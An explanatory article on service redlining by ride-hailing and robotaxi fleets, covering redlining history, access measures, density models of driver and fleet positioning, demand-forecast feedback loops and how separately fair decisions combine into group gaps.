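# Service redlining by profit-seeking fleets of autonomous agents

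## What service redlining by many agents means

Service redlining is the absence or worsening of a service in districts where many members of a disadvantaged group live, whatever the cause or intent. The word "redlining" comes from American mortgage lending, where it meant refusing loans to whole neighborhoods. People now use it for shops, taxis, deliveries and ride-hailing too. In most older cases, a person or company decided to stay away. When many vehicles and programs each pursue revenue, a district can lose its service without anyone deciding that it should.

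In an invented but ordinary case, three ride apps operate in a mostly Black district on the edge of a large US city. All three show the district on their maps, accept addresses in it and quote fares. At eight in the morning, the nearest free car is 19 minutes away, compared with 5 minutes downtown. Some drivers accept a trip and then cancel, and the fare is a third higher than for a ride of the same length elsewhere. None of the companies has a rule against serving the district. The first company's cars wait where last month's trips began, and few trips began in the district because few cars were waiting there. The second company's drivers choose where to work, and they have learned that a drop-off in the district means a long drive back without a passenger. The third company keeps its small fleet near the center, where pickups are quick.

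### From mortgage maps to apps

In 1933 the US government set up the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, a New Deal agency that refinanced mortgages in default so that families could keep their houses. The agency drew color-coded maps that graded neighborhoods by the risk of lending there, with red for the worst grade. In assigning grades, it considered the condition of the housing as well as the race, ethnicity and immigrant origin of the residents.

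How much later harm the maps themselves caused is a separate question. Metropolitics' *Before Redlining and Beyond* traces the practice to older racism in retail and to restrictive covenants, clauses that barred owners from selling or renting to people of certain races. It also warns that the constant search for the maps' legacy draws attention away from other past and present policies. For an auditor, then, a modern service gap that lies along an old red boundary is a reason to look closer, but it doesn't show what causes the gap today.

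People later applied the word to shops, and its meaning loosened. The Prevention Institute (2013), a US public-health nonprofit, used "retail redlining" for stores, grocers and restaurants that decide not to serve a community because of its ethnic or racial composition. That definition requires a decision and a racial motive. *Retail redlining in New York City* (2013) applied the phrase to a statistical pattern: after controls for retail demand, household income, population density and subway ridership, neighborhoods with a larger Black share were still farther from several kinds of shop. Such a result can't show who, if anyone, decided to keep shops away. LPE Project's *The Bad News About the Good Target* adds "consumer redlining", for chains that open in poorer neighborhoods with more people of color but give customers there a worse store, with messier shelves, longer lines and locked-up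 detergent.

Taxi drivers had long practiced both kinds of service redlining, passing Black people at the curb and refusing fares to outlying neighborhoods. Delivery firms drew the same complaint, most famously Amazon, whose same-day service in 2016 left out mostly Black parts of several cities. Self-driving cars came under suspicion before they had many paying riders, when there was very little service to measure. In Truthout's *Will Self-Driving Cars Take Us to Utopia or Urban Hell?*, from about 2019, Hana Creger of the Greenlining Institute, a California think tank on racial and economic justice, warned that if policymakers left the cars to the market, the wealthy would get a luxury service and everyone else would get congestion and decaying public transit.

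### Service area, coverage and access

There is now more robotaxi service to measure. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company and the US market leader, had opened to public riders in 15 US cities by mid-September 2026. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Invites Riders in 3 New Cities! Now In 14* (2026) counted 14 on September 1, and Popa's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas, its fourth new US city* (2026) reported one more two weeks later. In November Waymo was providing over half a million trips a week, according to Popa's *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (2026). DIGITIMES's *美中Robotaxi市場邁入爆發成長* (2026) put the US robotaxi fleet at nearly 6,000 cars, with over 6,700 more in six Chinese cities.

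Someone in a particular district learns little from a count of cities. CleanTechnica points out that Waymo doesn't serve the whole of any city on the list, and its Las Vegas territory was 24 square miles when Waymo described it in October 2026. A company's *service area* is the territory where it accepts requests at all. *Coverage* is the service people in a district can get in practice, counting availability, waiting time, cancellations and price. The invented district lies inside three service areas but has poor coverage.

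Outsiders can often see little more than a fleet's service area. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo's filing with the California Public Utilities Commission for the third quarter of 2026 lists 6,298 census tracts in 18 counties, up from 1,796 tracts in five. The published version omits the number of trips in each tract, so Hubbard reads the list as "a statement of intent more than a measure of growth". Cars on the street are also weak evidence that a district is served, because 47.9 percent of Waymo's California miles that quarter had no rider aboard, and an empty car passing through may be on its way to a busier district.

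Coverage can also change while the service area stays the same. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways because they kept driving into active construction zones. Popa reports that Waymo then paused freeway rides in every market but kept operating on surface streets. Riders at the outer edge of a service area presumably lost more than riders downtown, but checking this would require the missing trip counts.

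*Access* is narrower than coverage. It is the share of potential requests in a district that end in completed service. Suppose 100 residents would like a ride one evening:

- 20 never open the app, because it has let them down before.
- 30 open it, see the fare or the wait, and close it.
- 50 request a car, and 40 of them get one.

Access is 40 percent, but the company's completion rate is 80 percent (40 out of 50). The other 60 people do not appear in a record of completed trips, which is the main difficulty in measuring service redlining. *Spatial Distribution of Supply and the Role of Market Thickness* (Ghili and Kumar, 2021) works around this with *relative outflow*, a fleet's trips out of a district divided by its trips into it. Most people who ride into a district must also leave it, so a low ratio suggests that they struggled to get the same service for the return trip.

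A *coverage gap* is the difference in a stated measure of coverage between two groups of people or two districts. The measure has to be stated because the size of the gap can depend heavily on it. For example, the gap between the invented district and downtown is 14 minutes in waiting time but zero in service area.

### Three meanings of "many agents"

An *agent* is a decision-maker that pursues its own objective. A *fleet* is all the vehicles or couriers that one company offers through its app, whether a central program dispatches them or they choose where to work. An outcome is *emergent* when it results from the combined behavior of several agents and no single agent's rules specify it. "Many agents" can mean at least three things here, and both the remedy and who should answer for the gap depend on the meaning.

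**Vehicles or drivers.** In human-driven ride-hailing, each driver picks the area that pays best given where the other drivers are. Ghili and Kumar model this choice. A driver who leaves a sparse district makes it sparser, and so less attractive to the drivers who remain. This happens because of *economies of density*, the fall in cost or delay per trip when customers and vehicles are close together. No single driver empties the district, so disciplining one would achieve nothing. The company made none of these individual choices, but it can remedy the problem because it sets fares and wages and can pay drivers extra for working farther out.

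*Regulating Robotaxis*, an article in the *Southern California Law Review*, notes that companies have so far deployed automated vehicles only in fleets, and argues that a few fleet owners are easier to regulate than many drivers. If one central program positions every car, the cars aren't meaningfully separate agents, and the company can't attribute redlining to their choices, as a platform with human drivers might. If each car instead follows a policy trained on its own revenue, a problem like the one with human drivers could recur. The evidence for this possibility comes from theory and simulation.

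**When the fleets belong to competing companies**, each agent is a whole company. Each can reasonably decide that the district isn't worth sending cars to, and it breaches no duty unless a law or permit requires it to serve the district. This case is the most likely to produce a *responsibility gap*, a harmful joint outcome for which no single agent or person can be held answerable. It is then up to a city or state to fix the problem, by attaching service obligations to permits or paying for the missing trips. *Regulating Robotaxis* proposes a roughly similar duty for emergencies, when robotaxi companies would have to be able to meet the demand for transportation, individually or collectively.

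More competition may not help the district. *Regulating Robotaxis* favors open entry on the ground that competition lowers fares and improves service. But Ghili and Kumar, using trip records for Uber, Lyft and Via in New York City, found that supply was more skewed toward busy areas on the smaller platforms, and they warn that breaking up a large platform could hurt the outer regions. Both claims can be true, because a third fleet may benefit riders downtown but hurt riders at the edge if it shrinks the one fleet big enough to reach them. The New York evidence comes from human drivers and concerns density, not race.

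**Software components inside one company.** One program forecasts demand, another sets prices, another assigns cars to requests, and another moves idle cars around. Each has its own target and often its own team. Each may pass a *local check*, a fairness or compliance test applied to one agent at a time. The pricing program charges the same rate everywhere for the same expected driving time, pickup included. The assignment program sends the nearest free car to each request. The positioning program moves idle cars to where demand is forecast. Residents still wait 19 minutes, and only a *population-level measure*, a statistic computed over the combined outcomes of all the agents, will show it. It is much easier to tell who is answerable in this case, since one company owns every component, but the company may not have a person with the authority to change all of them together.

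A real city can have all three at once, as the invented district does.

### Designed, noticed or emergent

Exclusion also varies with what people knew. It is designed when someone sets a rule or draws a boundary to leave a district out, as with the mortgage maps and the decision that the Prevention Institute describes. It is noticed and left alone when nobody planned the gap but staff saw it in their figures and carried on. It is emergent when nobody planned the gap and nobody inside the company has yet looked for it.

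These cases look identical from outside the company. The New York shop distances, for example, fit any of them. Only internal records such as messages, test results and dashboards can distinguish them. The classification can also change, since an emergent gap becomes a noticed one when an analyst sees it in the data. This gives companies an incentive not to compute waiting times by district, so that they can keep saying they didn't know.

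Two legal concepts apply across these categories. *Disparate treatment* is treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race. *Disparate impact* is unjustified harm to a protected group from a rule that does not mention the group, though how far US law covers such harm depends on the statute. Designed exclusion is disparate treatment if someone drew the boundary to avoid Black residents, but at most disparate impact if they drew it to avoid long pickups. An emergent gap will usually raise only the question of disparate impact.

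### Discrimination, or demand and cost

People who agree on every fact about a district can still disagree about whether it has suffered discrimination.

Some people judge service redlining by its outcome, because residents who wait 14 minutes longer miss the same shifts and appointments whether or not anyone intended the delay. Lenders and covenants also helped determine who could live where and who could build wealth, so a program that follows seemingly neutral inputs such as income or last year's trips will carry some of those decisions forward. *Retail redlining in New York City* is good evidence for this view because the gap remained after controlling for demand, income and density.

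Others see this as ordinary business. Companies send cars where riders are plentiful, pickups are short and streets are manageable, and on this view a company that applies one cost test to every district treats them all alike. Ghili and Kumar derive unequal access from a model with no racial term. In their model, even a platform free to set prices and wages would reduce the tilt toward dense areas but not remove it, because long pickups cost the platform money too. Someone would have to bear the burden of adding cars in underserved areas, possibly other riders through higher fares or longer waits. Safety can also be a real constraint, for example around construction workers on California's freeways.

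Much of the dispute comes down to which differences an analyst may subtract before calling the remainder discrimination. Subtracting past trips is risky, since poor service keeps past trips low and the control can hide the very thing under study. Income is harder. Ghili and Kumar treat the demand that a company sees in a district as a product of two things, which in simplified notation is

$$D = M \times s(p)$$

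Here $M$ stands for everyone who might want a ride, and $s(p)$ for the share of them who would pay the fare $p$. The model lets $M$ and $p$ differ between districts but assumes that people everywhere respond to a given fare in the same way. If residents of a poorer district are less able to pay a given fare, some of the missing rides there are due to low incomes and not a shortage of cars. One side will call that ordinary demand, and the other will answer that the older discrimination still works partly through poverty.

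The term "service redlining" covers missing service whatever the cause, so it doesn't settle whether the harm is justified. "Disparate impact" applies only to unjustified harm. Cost is most plausible as an explanation for missing service in sparse districts. It is least plausible where two districts have the same density and demand but different demographics and different service.

### The order of an audit

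An auditor examining the invented district first asks whether vehicles seeking revenue would drift away from it, whether decisions that each look fair could add up to the 19-minute wait, and how the pricing software affects people who might have ridden. Understanding these possible mechanisms helps the auditor choose a measure of coverage and decide which records to request. The auditor then checks whether the district is inside the service area, because a district outside it needs a different inquiry from one that is inside but badly served. These steps need to come before testing whether the gap follows race or another protected trait after accounting for legitimate differences. If it does, the auditor traces the gap to particular drivers, fleets or components and works out who is legally answerable. Repair is the last step, but measurement continues afterward because the agents will adjust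 to the changes.

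## How vehicles seeking revenue come to leave districts unserved

Cars can leave a district even if its residents request as many rides as people elsewhere and pay the same fares. Longer pickup times in a more spread-out district are enough to cause this if each driver works wherever the hourly income is highest. Ghili and Kumar built a model of this process simple enough to check with a calculator. Most of the evidence for the process comes from theory and simulation, with some support from records of human-driven ride-hailing.

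### Idle time and pickup time

Suppose that riders everywhere pay the same fare and that drivers everywhere earn the same amount per ride. A driver's hourly income then depends only on the wait between one passenger and the next. In a district with $n$ cars, that wait is

$$W = \frac{n}{\lambda} + \frac{t}{n}$$

where $\lambda$ is the number of requests per period from people willing to pay the fare, and $t$ is the size of the district.

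The first term is idle time, when the driver waits for the app to assign a request. The $n$ cars share $\lambda$ requests per period, so each car gets one every $n/\lambda$ periods, and adding cars makes every driver wait longer. The second term is pickup time, the drive to the passenger. Ghili and Kumar treat each district as a ring road with cars spaced evenly around it. A passenger at a random point on the ring is, on average, a quarter of a gap away from the nearest car. Adding cars shrinks the gaps and so shortens pickups, which creates the economies of density.

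Together the cars complete $n/W$ rides per period. Dividing by the number of requests gives access:

$$A = \frac{n/W}{\lambda} = \frac{1}{1 + t\lambda/n^2}$$

This formula leaves out people deterred by the fare. At a uniform fare, their share is the same everywhere in the model, so omitting them doesn't affect comparisons between districts.

If the cars were divided in proportion to requests, idle time would be the same in every district, but pickups would take longer where requests are thinly spread. Some drivers would therefore move to a denser district. Their departure would shorten idle time for the drivers who stay, which would eventually stop others from leaving, but by then the sparse district would have fewer cars per request than the dense one. Ghili and Kumar prove that this happens for any number of districts, as long as their densities differ.

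Each departure also lengthens pickups for the drivers who stay. Their shorter idle time more than makes up for this until the number of cars in the district falls below $\sqrt{\lambda t}$. After that, every further departure leaves the remaining drivers worse off and gives them a reason to follow. The driver who leaves doesn't share this loss, and drivers in the dense district gain little from the extra car because pickups there were already short.

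### One fleet, two fleets, three

Take two districts that each produce 10 requests every ten minutes. The compact district has $t = 2$ and the spread-out district has $t = 8$. There are 40 cars, and each driver chooses where to work.

With 20 cars in each district, drivers would idle for 20 minutes in both, but a pickup would take 1 minute in the compact district and 4 minutes in the spread-out one. Drivers move to the compact district until the total wait is about 23 minutes in both, which leaves about 21.7 cars in the compact district and 18.3 in the spread-out one. Access is then 96 percent in the compact district and 81 percent in the spread-out one.

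Suppose the same 40 cars and the same riders are split equally between two companies, and each rider uses only one app. Each fleet then has 20 cars and receives 5 requests per period from each district. About 12.1 of its cars settle in the compact district and 7.9 in the spread-out one. Pickups in the spread-out district now take about 10 minutes, and access there falls to 61 percent, while the compact district still gets 94 percent. Access falls even though the city has lost no cars or riders, because each fleet has fewer cars on the same roads. Pickup time therefore matters more to its drivers, and they crowd further into the compact district.

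With three equal fleets, no stable split of cars serves both districts. A driver's total wait in the spread-out district is shortest, at about 31 minutes, when about five of the fleet's 13.3 cars work there. The other eight cars then wait 27 minutes in the compact district, so drivers keep leaving the spread-out one. Unless nearly all of them started in the spread-out district, they end up in the compact district, where access is 96 percent, leaving the spread-out district with no access.

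Even a single fleet can get stuck serving only the compact district. If the spread-out district starts with fewer than about 2.2 of the 40 cars, pickups there take so long that those few drivers leave too. All the drivers would be better off if both districts had service, because each would wait 23 minutes instead of 41, but no driver can bring that about alone.

The example probably makes the collapse look sharper than it would be in a real city, for two reasons. First, many people use more than one app, which makes two fleets behave more like one. Rakoff, Smith and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dynamics of supply and demand for competing shared mobility services* that many US drivers are willing to work for both Uber and Lyft. Second, cars in a city are scattered over an area rather than around a ring, so the expected distance to the nearest one is inversely proportional to the square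 root of their density. Halving the number of cars therefore lengthens pickups by about 41 percent, rather than doubling them as it would on a ring.

The effect also fades as a platform grows, and Ghili and Kumar prove that the gap in access shrinks toward zero. In a model that Rakoff and colleagues fitted to about 19 million New York trips from September 2024, density contributed only 0.3 to 0.5 minutes to a wait of roughly 5 minutes. They grouped the trips mostly by borough, which would hide differences between neighborhoods, but the theory does predict a small effect in a market that large. US robotaxi fleets are much smaller and spread over many cities, so their situation is probably closer to the example with two or three small fleets than to Uber's in New York.

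Field data support the model's main assumption. Using driver-level records from Ride Austin, a nonprofit ride-hailing service in Texas, Ghili and Kumar found that pickup times strongly affect where drivers choose to work. Their New York finding about smaller platforms also fits the model. The published version of the study, *Spatial Distribution of Access to Service*, adds that the model's predictions hold whether the economies of density arise among drivers or among riders.

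### When one owner controls every car

When cars leave a spread-out district, pickups there take longer. A company that controls every car loses rides as a result, so it would usually keep more cars there than drivers choosing for themselves would.

If a central program positioned the 13.3 cars of one of the three fleets to complete as many rides as possible, it would put about 5.5 cars in the compact district and 7.8 in the spread-out one. Access would be 82 percent in the compact district and 70 percent in the spread-out one, and the fleet would complete 57 percent more rides than it does when all its cars gather in the compact district. The table gives access in the compact district first, then in the spread-out district.

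| Equal fleets sharing 40 cars | Each car chooses for itself | A controller maximizes each fleet's completed rides |
|---|---|---|
| One | 96% and 81% | 93% and 88% |
| Two | 94% and 61% | 87% and 78% |
| Three | 96% and 0% | 82% and 70% |

*Regulating For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles for An Equitable Multimodal Transportation Network* (2023) contrasts human drivers, who reposition themselves for their own earnings, with automated cars, which a company can dispatch for the good of the whole system. This central control is the best argument for robotaxis, which might even fill gaps that drivers leave. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Autonomous Vehicles on Ride-Hailing Platforms with Strategic Human Drivers*, modeled a platform that uses both and found cases in which its most profitable plan is to leave the convenient districts to human drivers and send its own cars to districts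 the drivers would avoid.

However, central control helps the spread-out district only if the company has enough cars. If the fleet in the example shrinks from 13.3 cars to 6 and the requests stay the same, the controller that maximizes completed rides puts all six cars in the compact district.

Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Same-Day Delivery with Fair Customer Service*, trained one program to dispatch every vehicle in a delivery fleet and serve as many customers as possible. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which decisions work best. A dense region produced 400 requests a day and a sparse one 100, with the depot midway between them. With three vehicles, the program served 62 percent of requests in the dense region and 5 percent in the sparse one. With five, it served 78 and 59 percent. When the researchers gave equal weight to the worst-served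 region, three vehicles served 47 and 46 percent. Total deliveries fell by only 6.2 percent, so the original program had nearly stopped serving the sparse region for a small overall gain.

*Using Simple Incentives to Improve Two-Sided Fairness in Ridesharing Systems* (2023) warns that matching ride-hailing cars and riders for overall efficiency can make service worse in some areas than in others. The usual practice is also to move empty cars to high-demand areas, so *Scalable Ride-Sourcing Vehicle Rebalancing with Service Accessibility Guarantee* (2025) has to add a constraint to the learning problem to ensure a minimum level of access everywhere.

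Francisco Castro, Jian Gao and Sébastien Martin simulated midday ride-hailing in New York using data from 1.1 million trips, as reported in UCLA Anderson Review's *Uber's Conundrum*. A fleet of 13,000 human-driven cars served 93 percent of requests, and a fleet of 9,000 self-driving cars served 84 percent. With the self-driving fleet, service fell by about 5 percent in Times Square but by 13 percent in Stapleton, on Staten Island. Waits rose by about 1 minute in Times Square and by an average of 20 minutes in some suburbs. The self-driving fleet had 4,000 fewer cars, so these figures don't isolate the effect of central control. They may still be a fair guide to what would happen, since a company that has to buy its cars may well run fewer of them.

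*Sharing economy in the era of full automation* (Wang, Zhang and Ma, 2026) reports a more favorable result for Chicago. In its simulation, a platform owns 100 automated cars, rents more from private owners and dispatches all of them centrally. The platform served almost every request, including those on the periphery. But cars were plentiful, with more than an hour of empty vehicle time per request in every region, and travel times were fixed, so the simulation leaves out economies of density. When Wang and colleagues cut the pool of private owners to 1 percent, the platform served the airport and one residential zone best, and the commercial center fared worse. They suggest that the few remaining cars went where long trips brought high fares. When cars are scarce, a platform may therefore serve areas with long trips better than dense districts.

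### Once running costs count

The controller in the example has a fixed number of cars and pays nothing to run them. Suppose instead that each completed ride earns $m$ after its own costs, and that keeping a car on the road costs $k$ per period. The company's profit from a district with $n$ cars is

$$\frac{m\lambda n^2}{n^2 + t\lambda} - kn$$

Even with the best choice of $n$, this is positive only if

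$$\frac{\lambda}{t} > \left(\frac{2k}{m}\right)^2$$

The left side is the density of requests. A district below the cutoff gets no cars, however well the company coordinates them. Ghili and Kumar prove that such a cutoff exists for a platform that must pay drivers enough to keep them from taking other work. The algebra is the same for a robotaxi, with the hourly cost of charging, cleaning and supervising the car replacing the driver's wage.

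Splitting riders among companies lowers the cost at which each company leaves a district. In the example, a single company that received all the requests would leave the spread-out district when an hour of a car's time cost more than about 3.4 rides earn. For one of three companies sharing the requests, the limit is about 1.9 rides. Both limits are twice as high in the compact district. These figures leave out the time spent carrying passengers, so they are useful mainly for comparison.

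Removing the driver would bring more districts above the cutoff by lowering the running cost $k$. But Eno, a US transportation think tank, stresses the high fixed costs of buying or building automated cars and their digital infrastructure, and notes that companies have so far deployed robotaxis in dense, geofenced areas. Once a company has bought a car, the purchase price shouldn't affect where it sends the car. While cars are scarce, though, an hour in the spread-out district costs the company whatever the car could have earned downtown or in another city, which may be far more than the cost of electricity.

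Residents of outlying areas could also lose during the transition. In the model in *Planning and operation of ride-hailing networks*, human drivers first move to low-demand areas as automated cars take over the center, then leave the market as automation gets cheaper. Passengers in remote areas face higher trip costs even as the cost of automated cars falls, particularly after those cars start serving urban areas but before they reach remote ones.

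### How poor service becomes a forecast of low demand

A controller also relies on forecasts of where people want rides, and these are based mostly on records of past service. *Estimating Latent Demand of Shared Mobility through Censored Gaussian Processes* (2020) gives the example of a bike-sharing service with 100 bikes. On a busy day, the records show 100 bikes in use whether 100 or 300 people wanted one. A forecast trained on those records will understate demand most where supply was shortest.

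*Fairness-Enhancing Vehicle Rebalancing in the Ride-hailing System* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes how poor service can reinforce itself. The company moves idle cars to areas where it expects requests. Waits then grow in the areas the cars left, and some residents stop requesting rides. The company records less demand there and sends fewer cars. If its software also underestimates demand in disadvantaged neighborhoods, they get fewer cars from the start. Counting app openings doesn't reveal the problem either, because the most discouraged residents never open the app.

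The worked example shows that the forecast alone can nearly eliminate service in a district. Suppose one of the three fleets starts with its cars split evenly, and each month a central program divides them in proportion to the previous month's completed trips. Residents keep requesting rides, so true demand stays at its original level. Access in the spread-out district is 62.5 percent in the first month, 54 percent in the second, 28 percent in the twelfth and under 3 percent in the twentieth. No one instructs the program to leave the district, and each month the operator could show that cars had been sent where the rides were.

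The program ends up distributing cars exactly as self-interested drivers would. A district with $n$ cars completes $n/W$ trips. If the program keeps cars proportional to trips, the ratio of cars to trips, $n/(n/W) = W$, must be the same in every district, and drivers also equalize waits by moving between districts. Central control therefore gives no protection if the controller simply follows past trips. The controller in the table helped the spread-out district because it estimated how many rides an extra car would add. The loop also doesn't have to end in collapse. If one company had all 40 cars, the same rule would settle at access of 96 and 81 percent.

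Studies that measure the loop are harder to find than descriptions of it. Chen and colleagues simulated the customers' side for a year on a different map, where one region lay farther from the depot. Their baseline dispatcher accepted about 61 percent of requests from the farther region and 76 percent from the nearer one. Each month, requests from a region rose or fell by the difference between its service rate and the 70 percent that customers expected, so the farther region lost 9 percent of its requests after the first month and the nearer one gained 6 percent. By the end of the year, the baseline was completing fewer deliveries than the dispatcher that gave weight to the worst-served region. This reversal didn't occur when the simulated customers expected only 60 or 65 percent. Chen and colleagues also didn't retrain the dispatcher on the shrinking demand, so their simulation leaves out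 the part of the loop in which lost requests mislead the forecast.

*Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) proves a theorem about prediction software in general. If people leave a system when it predicts badly for them, and the operator retrains it on those who remain, the system fits the departing group less and less well, and more of them leave. The theorem depends on assumptions about how people respond, and it concerns classification errors, not pickup times.

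Public transit has an older version of the loop. In *A model of the vicious cycle of a bus line*, Bar-Yosef, Martens and Benenson (2012) describe an unregulated operator that runs fewer buses when ridership falls, which drives away more riders. The feedback can also run upward, with more riders bringing more buses. The direction depends on how many potential passengers there are and how many are captive, meaning they have no other way to travel. If ride-hailing works similarly, residents without cars could keep a poor service running by continuing to request rides despite long waits. The number of requests would then look normal in the places where people suffer most from the delay.

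### How the gap comes to fall on particular groups

Since the Ghili and Kumar model contains no racial groups, a disparity between groups appears only when they live in different districts, and then its size is simple to calculate. With two districts, the gap in access between two groups is

$$(\text{difference in the share living in the spread-out district}) \times (\text{difference in access between the districts})$$

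Suppose that 70 percent of a city's Black residents and 30 percent of its white residents live in the spread-out district, and that everyone is equally likely to want a ride. When drivers choose where to work, the racial gap in access is about 6 percentage points with one fleet, 13 with two and 39 with three, even though the degree of segregation is the same. If both groups were split evenly between the two districts, the gap would be zero in all three cases, but service in the spread-out district would be just as poor.

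The direction of the gap depends on the city. Many Black and Latino neighborhoods in the United States are compact and close to the center, so distance alone would give them better service in the model. But $\lambda$ counts only people who will pay the fare. If few enough people can afford a ride, requests in a crowded neighborhood are as thinly spread as in a suburb, and drivers face the same long pickups. Guo and colleagues map poverty and ride-hailing demand in New York and find low demand in poorer areas, including upper Manhattan and the Bronx, which are densely populated. Such a map can't show how much of the low demand is due to income and how much to earlier poor service.

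Trip length and destination can add to the disparity. In the simple model, drivers earn the same for every ride. In the model of Gao and colleagues, pay rises with trip length, and a car that drops someone in a quiet district must either wait there or drive away empty. A driver then earns less from a resident who takes short rides to a clinic or grocery store, even though the pickup is the same. A resident who commutes home from downtown in the evening leaves the driver where there are few new requests. If jobs and shops are unevenly spread, as they often are between segregated neighborhoods, these differences follow group lines even if no program has data on race.

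Citywide income inequality changes who benefits from ride-hailing. In *Ridesourcing platforms thrive on socio-economic inequality*, de Ruijter, Cats and van Lint (2024) simulated travelers and job seekers in a city resembling Amsterdam and varied the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone equal) to 1. When it rose from 0.25 to 0.65, roughly the range between the world's most equal and most unequal cities, ride-hailing's share of trips grew from 1.5 to 4.4 percent. Because many more people were willing to drive for low pay, the average wait fell to under a minute, and drivers' average earnings dropped from €12.17 to €5.81 an hour. Much of the growth in ridership came from the people who valued their time most, and almost one in five of the top 5 percent used the service in the most unequal case.

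Inequality also weakened the platform's incentive to keep fares low. At a Gini coefficient of 0.2, the platform earned 63 percent more profit by charging €1 per kilometer instead of €1.50. At 0.65, the fare made little difference to profit. The simulation compares cities rather than districts, and part of the effect of inequality comes from cheap labor, which a driverless fleet wouldn't need. But wealthy riders would still pay to save time, so a robotaxi company would still have reason to place its cars near them.

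## How separately fair decisions add up to unequal coverage

In the example with two or three fleets, each fleet served the spread-out district worse than the compact one, so an auditor could have found the gap in any one company's records. A gap can also arise when every company serves both districts equally well by its own figures, or when every program inside a company passes its local check. In those cases, the gap depends on whether the separate refusals fall on the same people. The mathematics is exact, but the evidence that this happens in practice comes from lending, hiring and simulations, not vehicle fleets.

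### Combining fair decisions

In *Fairness Under Composition*, Dwork and Ilvento (2018) studied fairness when people face several classifiers, programs that sort cases into outcomes such as "accept" and "refuse". They mostly used individual fairness, which requires that people who are similar for the purpose at hand have similar chances of each outcome. They proved that a system can violate this standard even when each of its classifiers meets it and everyone faces the same classifiers.

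Often a person needs only one acceptance, such as one college place, one loan or one ride home. If an app gives someone a ride with probability $p$, two such apps acting independently give a ride with probability $1-(1-p)^2$. If two residents have chances of 80 and 90 percent on each app, a second app raises their chances to 96 and 99 percent and shrinks the gap between them from 10 points to 3. But if they start at 10 and 20 percent, their chances rise to 19 and 36 percent, and the gap grows to 17 points. Dwork and Ilvento proved that adding another fair classifier does not make the combined system less fair if everyone already has at least an even chance of one acceptance and the new classifier also gives everyone at least an even chance. A second app is therefore more likely to widen differences where service is already poor.

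Group averages can diverge too. Suppose every resident of one district gets a car on 75 percent of attempts. In another district, half the residents always get a car and the other half get one on 50 percent of attempts, so the average is also 75 percent. If residents who fail can try a second, independent app with the same success rates, 93.75 percent of residents in the first district and 87.5 percent in the second end up with a car. Dwork and Ilvento, who give this example, regard such a failure as more or less a technicality, because the second attempt brings everyone's chances closer together. An auditor comparing the districts would still record a new gap of about 6 percentage points.

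A resident usually needs several decisions within one company to go well in a row. Dwork and Ilvento give the example of a student who needs both admission and enough financial aid. For a ride, the app must quote an affordable fare, the assignment program must find a car, and the car must arrive. Suppose a district's success rate at each stage is 90 percent of the downtown rate. Each stage would satisfy the four-fifths rule, a US employment guideline that treats a selection rate below 80 percent of the highest group's rate as a warning sign. But the district's success rate across all three stages would be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 percent, of the downtown rate, which fails the rule.

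Two services can also compete for the same person or vehicle. Dwork and Ilvento describe one advertiser offering jobs and another offering household goods. Each chooses its audience fairly, but the household advertiser bids more for new mothers, who then see fewer job ads. If the job advertiser then bids more for women in general, it can reach men and women equally while new mothers still see fewer of its ads. A fleet that carried both passengers and parcels could have the same problem. Its passenger program might accept 80 percent of requests both downtown and in the district whenever a car was free. But if parcels took 10 percent of the cars downtown and 40 percent in the district, riders would get cars 72 percent of the time downtown and 48 percent in the district.

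### Two companies with equal refusal rates

In *Fairness under Competition*, Gradwohl, Shapira and Tennenholtz (2025) worked out how large the joint gap can be when two lenders are each fair. They count a lender as fair if it meets equal opportunity, which requires it to refuse the same share of each group's borrowers who would repay. For a fleet, the equivalent of a borrower who would repay is a request that the fleet could serve safely and the passenger would pay for.

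Label the two districts 0 and 1. Let $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ be the shares of such requests that the two companies refuse. Each company's share is the same in both districts, so each passes. A refusal is a yes-or-no event, and its standard deviation is $\sigma_i = \sqrt{\beta_i(1-\beta_i)}$. Let $\rho^a$ be the correlation between the two companies' refusals in district $a$ (the superscript is a label, not a power). It is 0 when the refusals are independent and 1 when both companies refuse exactly the same requests. The definition of correlation then gives the share of requests that both refuse:

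$$\beta_1\beta_2 + \rho^a\sigma_1\sigma_2$$

The first term is the share of double refusals that chance would produce, and it is the same in both districts. Subtracting one district from the other therefore leaves

$$\text{joint gap} = \sigma_1\sigma_2\,|\rho^0-\rho^1|$$

Suppose each of two fleets refuses 20 percent of requests in both districts, so $\sigma_1\sigma_2 = 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$. Downtown, the refusals are independent, and both fleets refuse the same request only 4 percent of the time. In the other district, both fleets refuse the same 20 percent of requests. The joint gap is 16 points, although each company's records show an 80 percent acceptance rate in both districts. A third fleet with the same refusal pattern would cut the unserved share downtown to 0.8 percent but leave it at 20 percent in the other district. If the correlation between the two fleets' refusals in the second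 district were 0.5 instead, 12 percent of requests there would go unserved and the gap would be 8 points.

The gap in this example is largest, at 20 points, if the two fleets never refuse the same request downtown. Gradwohl and colleagues point out that this maximum shrinks as the classifiers make fewer mistakes. The gap also depends on how much value a second offer adds. If it adds as much as the first, the gap vanishes, and if it adds more, the group whose refusals coincide is better off. A rider usually needs one car, so a second offer adds little beyond a chance of a lower fare or shorter wait.

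When programs act in sequence inside one company, more requests get through if the programs refuse the same ones. If two programs each block 20 percent of requests, 64 percent get through when they block independently and 80 percent when they block the same requests. A shared map could therefore reduce failed requests inside a company but increase the number of residents whom every company refuses.

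### Customers whom only one company serves

Gradwohl and colleagues identify a second source of unfairness, which needs no correlation at all. Suppose the companies' refusals are independent everywhere, but their customers overlap more in one group than in the other. Let $\gamma^a$ be the share of group $a$ that both companies serve, and assume that at least one company serves everyone. If each company refuses a share $\beta$ of good requests, the joint gap is

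$$\beta(1-\beta)\,|\gamma^0-\gamma^1|$$

Suppose each company independently refuses a share $\beta$ of 20 percent of requests in its service area. All of downtown lies in both service areas, but half of the other district's residents live in only one. Residents with two apps are refused by both 4 percent of the time, while those with one app go unserved 20 percent of the time. On average, 12 percent of requests in the other district go unserved, 8 points more than downtown. A check that looks only at requests inside each company's own service area will miss this gap. Residents outside both areas would add to it.

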